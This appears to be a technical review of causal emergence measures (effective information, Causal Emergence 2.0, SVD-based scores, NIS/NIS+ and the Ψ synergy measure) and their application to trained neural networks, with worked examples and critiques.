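The uniform case is therefore a useful test of the other measures. In the noisiest version of the system, each state moves to any of the eight states in the other group with probability 1/8. Every possible transition then has the same scores:

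| Measure | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Sufficiency | 0.13 | 1 |
| Eells: sufficiency + necessity − 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Suppes: probability of the effect given the cause, minus its overall probability | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Lewis: Eells's score divided by sufficiency | 0.53 | 1 |
| EI divided by its maximum | 0.25 | 1 |

Mutual information is the same at both levels, as it must be, while all the other scores rise on identical trials. So Comolatti and Hoel are right that some causal scores increase without any change in the interventions. The data processing inequality doesn't apply to the scores of Eells, Suppes and Lewis, because they rate the link between one particular cause and one particular effect, and grouping changes which cause and effect those are. The micro effect is one of eight equally likely states, while the macro effect is any of those eight.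 Eells's score rises to 0.53 when we group only the effects, and to 1 when we group the causes as well, because no alternative cause then produces the effect.

Not every grouping produces these gains. If we put all sixteen states into one group, sufficiency is still 1, but Suppes's score drops to zero because the effect happens whatever the cause. Scores of this kind are therefore higher for macrostates that fit the system's structure. A higher score doesn't mean the micro description is missing information, since the mutual information is 1 bit throughout.

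In the last row, the normalized score rises instead because the maximum falls from 4 bits for sixteen states to 1 bit for two, while both levels carry 1 bit. Hoel builds Causal Emergence 2.0 on this score and cites its gains under matched distributions as an advantage over EI.

Comolatti and Hoel offer two further defences of EI. The first is that individual transitions can score higher at the macro level even when the average does not. That is possible, but other transitions must then score low enough to offset the gains. The second is that mutual information is not traditionally a causal measure. This is an awkward defence, because the theory's original score is mutual information under a chosen set of interventions.

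### What survives of the claim

EI increases only if the interventions change, but the system determines which changes help. In the eight-state system, uniform micro interventions put seven eighths of the trials on states with identical effects. The macro description reduces this repetition by giving the isolated state half the trials. A positive CE can therefore reflect a real property of the transition matrix, which is that many of its states are poor choices for an experiment that tries every state equally often.

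A good grouping can also preserve all the information at the micro level. In the random system, grouping eight states into two loses none on matched trials. This is lossless compression, which Hoel wanted his theory to go beyond, but it is still useful for understanding a network with billions of possible states.

Hoel's stronger claim, that the macro level has causal power the micro level lacks, fails when both levels are measured in bits on the same trials. A study that reports causal emergence in a neural network could address this objection by also reporting the micro score on the macro trials. If that score equals the macro EI, the grouping keeps all the information those trials provide about the next state. If the micro score is higher, the difference is the number of bits lost in the grouping.

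## Causal Emergence 2.0 and the sharing of causal contribution among scales

In 2025 Hoel replaced effective information (EI) with a score that has no size term. *Quantifying emergent complexity*, the version of the theory published in *Patterns* in January 2026, explains why. The original theory relied on a uniform intervention distribution and, in Hoel's view, missed some cases of macro causation. It also credited only the level with the highest EI, although engineers describe a computer as circuitry, machine code and an operating system, and each description seems to matter.

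Causal Emergence 2.0 divides causal contribution among levels. A macro level adds to the micro level's contribution, whereas in the earlier version it superseded the micro level.

### From causal primitives to a score

The theory starts with two quantities from Comolatti and Hoel's survey: sufficiency, P(e | c), and necessity, 1 − P(e | not c). Hoel calls them the causal primitives. He averages each over all the system's transitions, adds the averages and subtracts 1. For a single transition, sufficiency plus necessity minus 1 is Eells's score from the previous section.

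Most of the examples below use a version built from entropy. Determinism takes the place of sufficiency, and specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy, takes the place of necessity:

CP = determinism + specificity − 1 = EI / log₂ n

CP is the original theory's "effectiveness" under a new name. The perfect light switch and the perfect 256-position dial both have a CP of 1, although their EI differs.

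The divisor makes the score depend on how many states the analyst counts. *Consilience in Causation* acknowledges this for determinism, with the example of a state that leads to any of four states with equal probability. If the system has only those four states, the determinism is 0. If it had sixteen, the same behaviour would score 0.5.

### Climbing from the micro level

To divide causal contribution among scales, Hoel follows a path from the micro level, where every state is its own group, to a macro level. Each step merges some groups, and the change in CP, written ΔCP, is the new level's contribution. The path ends at the grouping with the highest CP or, if several tie, the one with the most states. The contributions add up to the difference in CP between the two ends of the path, which is the system's total causal emergence.

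Only groupings that pass a consistency check can be on the path. Hoel starts a random walker in each state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and discards the grouping if the two levels ever give different probabilities for where it is. This partly answers Eberhardt and Lee's objection by excluding their three-state example, where the grouped states lead to state 3 with different probabilities. But the two levels must match exactly, which they would almost never do if the transition probabilities were estimated from data.

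In one of Hoel's examples, an eight-state system starts with a CP of 0.66. Four of its states have identical transition probabilities, and merging them one by one raises CP to its maximum of 1, so further merging cannot increase it.

Another of his examples has two groups of four states, and from any state the system moves at random to one of the four states in the same group. At the micro level, all eight next states are equally likely overall, which gives 3 bits of entropy. Knowing the present state leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so EI is 1 bit. Merging each group gives two macrostates, each of which always leads to itself, so EI is again 1 bit. There is therefore no causal emergence under the original theory, but CP rises from 1/3 to 1.

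The table follows one path between these levels, taking states from the two groups alternately.

| Macrostates | From each group | EI (bits) | log₂ n | CP | ΔCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | – |
| 7 | 3 and 4 | 0.99 | 2.81 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 3 and 3 | 1 | 2.58 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 0.97 | 2.32 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
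| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

EI never exceeds its starting value. It falls slightly when the groups have unequal numbers of macrostates, because setting each macrostate equally often then gives more weight to the group with more macrostates. CP triples only because its divisor falls from 3 to 1.

The version that uses sufficiency and necessity has no logarithm, but it also rises, from 1/7 to 1. As with Eells's score, this happens because the effect changes from one particular state to any of four states.

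### Emergent complexity

Hoel also measures how evenly the gains spread along the path. Dividing each gain by the total gives its share pᵢ, and the emergent complexity is the entropy of the shares:

EC = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is zero if a single step supplies the whole gain, and log₂ L if L steps contribute equally.

Hoel compares two eight-state systems that are both eventually grouped into two macrostates of four states each. In the first, the states within each group are interchangeable. The last merge contributes most of the gain, so he calls the system "top-heavy", and its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the others. The total gain is only 0.13, but it is spread more evenly across scales, and the emergent complexity is 2.07 bits. Hoel takes the higher value as a sign of structure at intermediate levels.

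The ranking is sensible, but 1.67 bits is high for a system with no intermediate structure, since six steps allow at most 2.58 bits. The system's published values match a block system that stays in the same group with probability about 0.86 and otherwise crosses to the other. The present state then carries 0.41 bits about the next one at both ends of the path, and the change of divisor alone raises CP from 0.14 to 0.41. About a third of that rise occurs at steps that merge some interchangeable states but not others, and these steps supply most of the entropy. The path in the table likewise has an emergent complexity of 1.73 bits.

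The result also depends on the order of merging. If we merge all of one group before starting on the other, CP falls from 0.36 to 0.31 at the third step. That step's share is then negative, and the entropy formula is undefined for negative shares. Hoel's rule of taking the longest path doesn't determine which order to use, because both have six steps.

### Every grouping at once

Abel Jansma and Hoel remove the dependence on a single path in *Engineering Emergence*. For a small system, they calculate CP for every possible grouping of its states (4,140 groupings for eight states). A grouping's ΔCP is the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP among all the finer groupings that can be merged to form it. The groupings with a positive ΔCP form the system's "emergent hierarchy".

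Most groupings of states make no causal contribution. One example has five states: a source that the system leaves for good, two states that form a cycle, and two states where it ends up. Of the 52 possible groupings, only five contribute, and the division into source, cycle and end states contributes the most. In a six-state example, the micro level has a CP of 0.63. One way of forming three macrostates raises it to 0.84 and another lowers it to 0.13.

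Of the block system's 4,140 groupings, 225 keep the two groups apart, and 210 of those have a positive gain over every finer grouping. But 209 of the 210 only partly merge interchangeable states. A system can therefore have many contributing scales even when only one distinction matters.

Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the gains no longer add up to the total CP. They also drop the consistency check, reporting that it made no significant difference, but they don't show the data.

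Their measure of complexity has two parts. One averages the entropy of the gains over many paths, and the other rises when groupings with the same number of macrostates contribute unequally. They applied it to transition matrices built from 40-node networks, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many connections. When this tendency was weak, the gains clustered near the micro level, and when it was strong, they moved towards the coarsest levels. Complexity peaked near the strength that produces scale-free networks, where a few nodes have very many connections.

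Jansma and Hoel also designed systems with only one contributing macro level. Their building block is a cycle in which the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and moves to the next with probability 0.8. Merging part of a cycle brings no gain, but merging all of it leaves a single state that always leads to itself.

### More causal power or a more economical description

CP is the share of a description's capacity that helps to distinguish effects. In the block system, naming a microstate takes three bits, two of which make no difference to what happens next. Naming the group takes one bit, which determines the next group.

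There is a reasonable argument for calling this causal. Suppose the system moves from state 2 to state 3. It had to start in state 2's group, because no state outside that group leads to state 3, but it did not have to start in state 2 itself, since the other three states in the group could also have led there. Hoel makes the same point with the example of a thermostat.

However, the micro transition matrix also contains this fact, since four of its states have identical rows. Setting the system to state 2 makes it as certain to stay in the group as setting it to the group does. The macro description picks out a better event to name as the cause, but it gives the experimenter no additional control.

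The gain also depends on how much irrelevant detail the micro description contains. If each group had 1,024 interchangeable states instead of four, micro CP would be 1/11 and the gain would rise from 0.67 to 0.91, but the system would still carry one bit from each step to the next. Sorting a neural network's activations into finer bins could raise the gain in the same way, if the extra distinctions had no effect on the next step.

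CP can even rise when the macro level loses information. If both levels use the same trials, grouping n states into m raises CP whenever

I(macro) / I(micro) > log₂ m / log₂ n

A grouping of eight states into two therefore needs to keep only a little over a third of the information to raise CP. In two separate four-state cycles of the kind Jansma and Hoel use, the micro level carries 2.28 bits and has a CP of 0.76. Merging each cycle into a single state leaves 1 bit and raises CP to 1. The macro description can no longer be used to predict where in the cycle the system will be next, yet the theory counts it as an additional causal contribution.

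This makes CP a better measure of a description's economy than of its causal power. Economy is valuable when the full description is too large to use, but Hoel wants macro levels to offer more than that. *Engineering Emergence* argues that if macro levels offered only compression, they would be useful to observers without being causally relevant.

I found no source that replies directly to version 2.0 in 2026, but

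*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (November 2026) usefully frames the disagreement by treating emergence as an improvement in a chosen property under a chosen grouping, rather than as general superiority of the macro level. In the two-cycle system, merging improves CP and worsens EI, so whether this counts as emergence depends on which property the researcher chose.

### Does the choice of interventions still matter?

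Hoel still recommends setting the states of each level equally often, but he says the new theory can detect causal emergence without this. His evidence is the block system, where he uses the observed frequencies at the micro level and groups them for the macro level. The trials at the two levels then match, and CP still rises from micro to macro.

As with the sixteen-state system in the previous section, this happens because the divisor depends only on the number of states, not on how often each one occurs.

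The size of the gain still depends on the distribution. The block system never crosses between its groups, so its observed frequencies depend on where it starts. If 90% of runs start in one group, the present state carries 0.47 bits about the next state at both levels, and CP rises from 0.16 to 0.47. If every run starts in the same group, CP is zero at both levels and there is no causal emergence. This is a counterexample to Jansma and Hoel's claim that the existence of emergence does not depend on any specific assumptions about this distribution.

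### Estimating the gain without a full search

Since CP cannot exceed 1, the total gain cannot exceed 1 − CP(micro). Hoel suggests using this bound as a quick estimate of the gain, reasoning that large systems with enough structure may always have some macro level with a CP close to 1. But the bound can also be high for a system that is all noise and no structure. If each of eight states leads to any of the eight with equal probability, micro CP is 0 and the bound is 1, yet no grouping has a CP above 0.

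Finding the actual gain requires searching the possible groupings of states, and ten states already allow 115,975 of them. Jansma and Hoel's faster method repeatedly merges the pair of groups that gives the highest CP, and it branches to explore several paths. A single path from 40 states takes a manageable 10,660 evaluations, but even six on-off units have 64 joint states.

Jiang Zhang and colleagues avoid the search in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into independent input–output patterns and gives each a strength, its singular value σ. States with identical rows add no new pattern, so they produce singular values of zero. The method adds up the values and averages them over the N states:

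Γ = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_N, and γ = Γ / N

Γ reaches its maximum, N, only if every state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to, which is also when EI is highest. Zhang and colleagues prove that EI lies between log₂ Γ − log₂ N and 2 log₂ Γ, and their simulations suggest that it never exceeds log₂ Γ.

If only r of the singular values are above zero, they say that "clear" causal emergence occurs, with degree

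ΔΓ = Γ × (1/r − 1/N)

The block system has two singular values of 1 and six of 0, so Γ is 2 and ΔΓ is 0.75. Noisier systems have small singular values instead of zeros, and the researcher ignores those below a chosen threshold ε. Zhang and colleagues call causal emergence measured with such a threshold "vague".

They interpret the result as a gain in efficiency, which fits the economical reading of CP. In a 100-node network with five communities, reducing the system to five macrostates lowers Γ from 13.30 to 3.33 but raises γ from 0.13 to 0.67. They say the reduction loses a large amount of information but produces a small model that is more effective.

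The shortcut can mislead. The completely random eight-state system has one singular value of 1 and seven of 0, so its ΔΓ is 0.88, higher than the block system's. The only grouping that corresponds to this gain puts all the states together and carries no information.

ΔΓ can also exceed what any real macro model achieves. For the network of six deterministic units described earlier, ΔΓ is 2.23, which implies an average singular value of 2.55 over the eight patterns that remain. No transition matrix can have a γ above 1, and the actual macro model gains only 0.68. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* explains that discarding singular values can leave a matrix with negative entries or rows that do not sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues provide a separate clustering step to find genuine macrostates.

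Hoel adapts the method by dropping σ₁, which is at least 1 in every transition matrix. He averages the remaining singular values to get γ* and estimates causal emergence as σ₂ − γ*. This gives 0 for the random system and 6/7 for the block system, where it equals the gain in sufficiency plus necessity. Comparing each remaining singular value with γ* also distinguishes his two complexity examples. The top-heavy system has one value above γ*, by 0.61, while the system with intermediate structure has three, by 0.489, 0.06 and 0.06.

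Both versions still require the complete micro transition matrix, so researchers must simplify a neural network of ordinary size before applying either one.

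## Effective information measured in trained networks, and networks trained to find macro levels

The first direct measurements of effective information (EI) in trained networks got round the size problem by using very small networks. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, tracked EI while they trained classifiers with fewer than fifty units. They scored one layer at a time, treating the activations of one layer as the cause and those of the next as the effect:

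EI(L₁ → L₂) = I(L₁; L₂), with every unit in L₁ set independently and uniformly at random

They wanted to explain generalization, a network's success on inputs outside its training data, so they needed a score that does not depend on any one dataset.

### Continuous activations and the number of bins

A network layer is deterministic and its activations are continuous, so the mutual information between its inputs and outputs is usually infinite without rounding. If one unit's output is a one-to-one function of another's, the exact output determines the input to any number of decimal places. Marrow and colleagues therefore divided each unit's range into equal bins. They fed random activations into a layer, recorded which bins its inputs and outputs fell into, and calculated mutual information from the table of counts.

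For a single connection, the score rises with the weight to a peak and then falls. A very small weight barely affects the receiving unit. A sigmoid unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and a very large weight pushes it so close to 1 that most changes in the input make no difference. The peak is at a weight of e (about 2.72) for sigmoid units, coth 1 (about 1.31) for tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and 1 for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and otherwise pass the input through. So the connection with the largest weight in a network may not have the strongest causal effect.

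The height of the peak depends on the number of bins. A ReLU connection with weight 1 copies its positive input, so each input bin leads to the matching output bin. The EI is then log₂ of the number of bins, which is 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64. Marrow and colleagues found that the curve keeps its shape with 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins, and they argue that comparisons are safe as long as the number of bins stays fixed.

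That is right for differences between connections' scores but not for their ratios. Once the bins are fine enough, doubling their number adds about one bit to every connection's score. Two connections that score 3 and 2 bits with 8 bins would score about 6 and 5 with 64. Switching to the causal primitives score (CP) wouldn't help, since the weaker connection's CP would rise from 0.67 to 0.83.

### Sensitivity, degeneracy and the causal plane

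A deterministic layer cannot lose information through noise, so Marrow and colleagues replaced determinism with a quantity they call sensitivity. To calculate it, they randomize one input unit while holding the others at 0, measure its mutual information with one output unit, and add up the results for every pair. Degeneracy is whatever remains after subtracting EI:

EI = sensitivity − degeneracy

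They interpret degeneracy as the information lost because connections overlap, which makes it harder to tell from the output which inputs changed. But the subtraction also counts information that is copied to several outputs. Suppose one unit feeds two ReLU units, each with weight 1, and there are eight bins. Each connection carries 3 bits, so sensitivity is 6. The two outputs are identical, so together they carry only 3 bits, and degeneracy is 3 even though the outputs identify the input's bin exactly. In a densely connected layer every input feeds every output, so some of the measured degeneracy may be this kind of copying rather than loss.

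Holding the other inputs at 0 also affects sensitivity, because a sigmoid unit responds most steeply when its total input is zero. In ordinary use, the other inputs usually move the total away from zero.

The "causal plane" is a graph of sensitivity against degeneracy, with one point for each layer. EI is zero on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A layer's EI stays the same if the layer moves parallel to the diagonal during training, and rises if it moves towards the sensitivity side.

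Marrow and colleagues also compare the whole layer with its separate connections. This time they randomize all the inputs at once, add up the mutual information of every input–output pair to get EI_parts, and subtract:

φ_feedforward = EI − EI_parts

If an output is the parity of two on-off inputs, φ is 1, because only the two inputs together carry information about the output. In the copying example, φ is −3, because the sum counts the same 3 bits twice. They interpret a positive φ as a sign of informative joint effects and a negative φ as a sign of noisy ones, but the copying example has a negative φ without any noise.

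### What changed during training

One set of networks, with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units, learned to identify three species of iris from four measurements of the flower. The other learned to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The researchers shrank the MNIST images from 28×28 pixels to 5×5 and kept only the digits 0 to 4. The paper's text gives the digit network's layers as 25→6→6→5, but its graphs and the project's web page, *Examining the causal structures of artificial neural networks using information theory*, show a third hidden layer of six units. The researchers did three runs for each task and used ten million random samples for each EI measurement.

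EI changed most when the loss (the error that training reduces) fell fastest. It was roughly flat once the networks began to overfit, meaning that their performance on the training data and on new data diverged. Digit networks with tanh and ReLU units behaved in broadly the same way. Marrow and colleagues describe the match with the loss curve as qualitative.

This match may have a more ordinary explanation. With fixed bins, a layer's EI depends only on its weights. The weights also move fastest when the loss is falling fastest, because the networks were trained with plain gradient descent. For small steps, this method moves the weights in proportion to the gradient and lowers the loss in proportion to the gradient's square. Many other functions of the weights, such as the sum of their squares, could therefore follow a similar curve. The paper does not compare EI with any of these simpler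 functions.

On the causal plane, the layers of the iris networks mostly moved along the diagonal and stayed fairly close together, while those of the digit networks spread apart. Many layers first gained sensitivity and later degeneracy. According to the project's web page, the hidden layers drifted towards degeneracy just as overfitting began.

Marrow and colleagues suggest that this spreading apart may help a network generalize. To study the role of individual layers, they trained one digit network with a single hidden layer and another with five. Both were as accurate as the original. The layers of the smaller network moved a long way across the plane, while the five hidden layers of the larger one barely moved. Marrow and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the five layers were redundant. But all the information the larger network used about an image had to pass through those layers,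 so a layer that barely moves may still be doing something.

The digit networks also developed higher φ than the iris networks, which Marrow and colleagues attribute to the harder task. But the two kinds of network also differ in size, starting with the number of inputs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the architecture.

Yuan and colleagues go further in their survey, saying that changes in EI could determine a model's ability to generalize. The experiments don't establish that. Testing it would require comparing many networks that fit their training data equally well but perform differently on new data, to see whether EI predicts which ones do better.

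### Random inputs and wider layers

Marrow and colleagues regard uniform random activations as an unbiased sample of what a layer could receive, including data unlike anything in the training set. Such a sample is better suited to studying the layer's wiring in isolation than to studying how a network classifies digits, because two networks could classify every digit identically and still have different EI if they respond differently to noise.

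Images made of independent random pixels also vary little in overall brightness. In a 25-pixel image with each pixel drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average brightness falls between 0.39 and 0.61 about 95% of the time, and the range is narrower with more pixels. Such images hardly test how the network responds to very dark or very bright ones. A related problem in hidden layers is that some combinations of activations may never occur in use, because the units all receive the same inputs.

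*On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021), which adapts the method to choose which units to remove from a network, changes the interventions for this reason. It injects noise only at the network's input and lets the noise spread through the layers, so hidden units take only states that some input can produce. The noise is Gaussian instead of uniform, on the grounds that this is closer to real data, though the inputs are still not real images.

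The number of input units is the harder limit. With eight bins per unit, six input units have 262,144 joint states, so ten million samples give an average of about 38 per state. Twenty-five input units have about 4 × 10²² joint states, so almost no state comes up twice. An input state that appears only once seems to determine its output perfectly, even if it doesn't. The estimate is therefore close to the entropy of the outputs, and it overstates EI by the uncertainty about the output that remains when the input bins are known.

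Marrow and colleagues showed that their estimates of full EI level off by ten million samples for layers up to six units wide, and warned that wider layers may need many more. The 25-unit input layer of the digit networks is outside that range. If the estimate of its EI is too high, so is the estimate of its φ. EI_parts is much easier to estimate because it needs only a small table for each pair of units. For the larger layers, they measured EI_parts with up to two million samples and extrapolated the curve.

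### No macro level yet

These measurements do not test causal emergence, because Marrow and colleagues scored each layer at only one level of description, the binned activations of its units. They never grouped those states into macrostates and compared the two scores. Their EI could rise or stay flat during training whether or not a macro level scored higher.

A test would need one grouping of the layer's inputs and another of its outputs, or a recurrent network in which the same grouping applies to both. It would also need the micro score on the macro trials, for the reasons discussed under Aaronson's objection. For a six-unit layer with eight bins, the calculation would be large but feasible, provided researchers propose the grouping instead of searching for it.

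No measurement of EI or CP in a larger trained network appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In presenting Causal Emergence 2.0, Hoel names the multiscale structure of deep networks as a possible application and mentions interpretability and AI safety, but he does not carry out the application. The recent studies of reservoir networks and of agents trained by reward use measures that compare a whole with its parts.

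The closest work on language models is *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (2024), which measures the mutual information from one transformer block to the next at a micro and a macro level and compares the two. The micro variables are tokens influenced by only one input token, and the macro level is meant to capture the meaning of the sequence. The score is not EI, because the paper doesn't set the states uniformly at random.

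### Training a network to find the macro level

Other researchers use neural networks as instruments for finding macro levels in data. Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, start from a recorded time series with p numbers at each step and look for a shorter list of q numbers that follows its own rule. Their system, NIS, has three parts:

1. An encoder turns the p numbers into p new ones and keeps the first q as the macrostate.
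2. A second network predicts the next macrostate from the present one.
3. A decoder fills the missing p − q places with random numbers and runs the encoder's first step backwards to predict the next microstate.

The encoder first applies an invertible network, which loses no information. All the loss happens when the encoder then discards the last p − q numbers, and the researcher chooses how many to discard. Training minimizes the error in the predicted microstate. This rules out the trivial solution of mapping every microstate to the same macrostate, because the decoder could not reconstruct different microstates from a constant. Zhang and Liu train a version for each q and keep the one with the best EI score.

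Binning would not work here, so they treat the prediction network as a smooth function plus Gaussian noise, whose size they take from the network's prediction errors. An earlier theory by Pavel Chvykov and Hoel extended EI to continuous functions in a similar way. It implied that a smooth response has higher EI than a switch-like one when noise is low, and lower EI when noise is high. Yuan and colleagues connect this result with the advantage of digital over analogue circuits.

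For a network with n inputs and n outputs, and inputs drawn uniformly from a box of side L, the formula in bits is

EI ≈ n log₂(L / √(2πe)) + average of log₂|det J| − Σ log₂ σᵢ

J is the matrix of slopes of each output with respect to each input, and σᵢ is the typical error in output i. (Zhang and Liu print σᵢ² where the formula should have a logarithm, but they include the logarithm in their formula for comparing levels.) With a single variable, doubling the slope or halving the error adds one bit of EI. A variable that copies itself with an error of 1 over a range of 100 has an EI of about 4.6 bits.

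The first term grows with the number of dimensions, whether or not they are useful. Yuan and colleagues report that this gave the micro level an unreasonable advantage, so Zhang and Liu divide EI by the number of dimensions before comparing levels, which also makes L cancel out.

Dividing EI by the number of dimensions can raise the score of a macro level that discards information. Take two variables that each copy themselves over a range of 100, one with an error of 0.01 and the other with an error of 1. Their EIs are 11.2 and 4.6 bits, for a total of 15.8 bits, or 7.9 per dimension. A macro level that keeps only the precise variable has 11.2 bits per dimension, so the method would report a gain of 3.3 bits per dimension even though the macro level discards 4.6 bits. The accuracy requirement does more than the score to keep useful information in the macrostate. In practice it should reject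 this macro level, because the decoder could no longer predict the second variable.

The score also depends on the macro variable's units. If we express the variable in units ten times larger, its values and errors shrink tenfold, the slopes stay the same, and the formula adds another 3.3 bits per dimension. Cancelling L assumes that a box of the same numerical size suits both levels, which is hard to justify when a network has learned the macro variable.

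Zhang and Liu prove that the macro model carries exactly as much mutual information as the complete model, which maps a microstate to a predicted microstate. If training succeeds, that amount is close to the information in the data and doesn't depend on q. The levels therefore carry about the same information under the data's distribution, as the data processing inequality would suggest. Any difference in the score must come from using uniform inputs and dividing by the number of dimensions.

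### Results on simulations and brain scans

Zhang and Liu tested NIS on systems with known answers. In one, two sensors each measure the position and velocity of a mass on a spring. Their errors are equal and opposite, so adding the readings cancels them. NIS recovered the true position and velocity from the four readings, and its score peaked at q = 2, the correct number of variables. On Hoel's random eight-state system, it found the expected grouping without being given any information about it.

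NIS is trained only for prediction, and EI is used only afterwards. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023; published in *National Science Review* in 2025) made EI part of the training. Its version, NIS+, adds a network that predicts the present macrostate from the next one, which pushes the encoder towards macrostates whose past is easy to recover. NIS+ also gives rare macrostates more weight to approximate a uniform distribution, but this cannot supply states that are absent from the data.

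The first test used a simulated epidemic. The researchers took the proportions of healthy and infected people, duplicated them, and added noise to make a four-number microstate. NIS+ predicted ten steps ahead more accurately than NIS and several other networks, even when the training data excluded every case in which a third or less of the population was healthy. The comparison with NIS is the most useful because the two systems share a design and differ mainly in whether training maximizes EI.

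The second was a simulation of sixteen flocking birds in two groups that turn at different rates. The score was highest with eight macro numbers, and an analysis of the encoder showed that four depended mainly on the positions of one group and four on those of the other. The score rose when Yang and colleagues added noise to the measurements and fell when they added noise to the birds' movements. Combining many measurements can cancel errors in observing a bird but can't undo a random turn that the bird made.

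Yang and colleagues then applied NIS+ to brain scans of 830 people watching the same film clip, after reducing each scan to 100 regions. They trained it on scans from 800 people and tested it on the other 30. The score was highest with a single macro number, which drew mostly on visual areas, and they conclude that one number per time step can represent the brain activity. In scans of people at rest, the score was highest with seven macro numbers.

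NIS+ predicted well with either 1 or 27 macro numbers, but with 27 its errors grew more slowly as it predicted further ahead. The EI score with 27 was negative, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the better predictions might be due to overfitting. That explanation is odd because the errors were measured on the 30 people held out of training, where overfitting normally makes predictions worse. A simpler explanation is that the extra numbers carry useful but less precise information, which lowers the EI score because it is averaged over dimensions.

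### Emergence in the data and emergence in the network

A positive score from NIS+ concerns the epidemic, flock or brain that produced the data. It doesn't show that NIS+ itself has a macro level. The same is true of the networks that McSharry, Kaplanis and colleagues (2024) train to find macro variables with a different measure, Ψ, in *Learning diverse causally emergent representations from time series data*.

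A researcher could apply such a method to another trained network by treating its recorded activations as the time series, though neither NIS paper does this. The method assumes a single update rule, so it would work best on a recurrent network.

Even then, the result would need careful interpretation. A researcher can record activations almost exactly, so there would be little of the measurement noise that raised the score in the flock. If the network is also deterministic and the record includes its inputs, a perfect micro model would have zero error. The σ in the formula at the micro level would then measure how poorly the micro model had learned to predict the activations. Thousands of activations are harder to predict than ten macro numbers, so the macro level could score higher because the micro model needed more training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that insufficient training can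 lead to false reports of causal emergence. A researcher could check for this by training the micro model longer, or on more data, and seeing whether the gain shrinks.

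## The whole against its parts: the Ψ measure and synergy in trained networks

Rosas and colleagues compare a macro variable with a system's parts taken one at a time, so the macro variable can score higher even when both scores come from the same trials. The comparison also needs no uniform interventions, so researchers can run it on recordings of a network's ordinary activity. It relies on sorting information by which parts carry it.

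### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition divides what two sources, X₁ and X₂, tell about a target, Y. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, use eyesight as an example. Colour is redundant because we still see it with either eye closed, while stereoscopic depth is synergistic because it takes both eyes. In symbols:

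I(X₁;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The standard example of pure synergy is exclusive-or, where Y is 1 if exactly one of two on-off inputs is on. As with parity, if the inputs are independent fair coin flips, each alone carries zero bits about Y and the two together carry one bit. The redundant and unique terms are therefore zero, and the whole bit is synergistic.

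Exclusive-or is an easy case because the single inputs carry nothing. In general there are three equations and four unknowns, so the researcher has to add a rule for one of the terms. A common choice sets redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes this minimum rule as standard for Gaussian variables but only an upper limit on redundancy elsewhere. Rearranging the equations gives

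synergistic = I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y) + redundant

so any overestimate of redundancy inflates synergy by the same amount. Suppose two unrelated on-off units each copy their own state forward, and the target is the next state of the pair. Each unit carries 1 bit, and together they carry 2. The sensible answer is 1 unique bit each. The minimum rule sees two equal amounts, treats them as the same information, and reports 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

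### When a macro variable counts as emergent

Rosas and colleagues call a macro variable V causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. A stricter definition requires that no group of k parts carries that information. They prove that a system has an emergent macro variable exactly when its parts hold synergistic information about its future. A researcher can therefore show that such a variable exists without identifying it.

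They distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "downward causation", V predicts the future of an individual part, as when the parity of all the units determines the next state of unit 1. In "causal decoupling", V predicts its own future or that of another collective variable. The pair of units that preserves its parity nine times in ten is an extreme case of causal decoupling, because the pair's present state doesn't help predict the next state of either unit alone.

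The meaning of "causal" depends on how the transition probabilities are obtained. Mediano and colleagues explain that the same formulas can have an interventionist interpretation if the probabilities are those an experimenter would get by setting the states. When the probabilities come from observation alone, "causal" generally means only "predictive".

The full decomposition has so many terms that it becomes impractical with six or more parts. Rosas and colleagues therefore offer a test that needs only ordinary mutual information:

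Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

For the parity pair, Ψ is 0.53 − 0 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence. If V contained no information about its own future beyond what single parts contain, the sum over parts would count each piece of that information at least once. The sum would then be at least as large as I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁), so Ψ could not be positive.

A positive Ψ doesn't mean that the parts interact. Ten independent Gaussian units, each correlated 0.9 with its own next value, give a positive Ψ when V is their average. V is also correlated 0.9 with its next value, which amounts to 1.20 bits. Each unit's correlation with the next average is only 0.28, or 0.06 bits, because the other nine units vary too. The ten units contribute 0.61 bits in total, so Ψ is 0.59 bits, higher than for the parity pair. Ψ is positive here because the information about V's future is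 spread across many units.

### Shared information and the corrected estimators

Ψ can also be negative when emergence is present, because the sum counts shared information once for every part that has it. Suppose we add to the parity pair some units that all permanently hold the same bit, and let V consist of the parity and this shared bit. V carries 1.53 bits about its own future. With one added unit, Ψ is 0.53. With two it is −0.47, and with ten it is −8.47, although the parity's behavior doesn't change.

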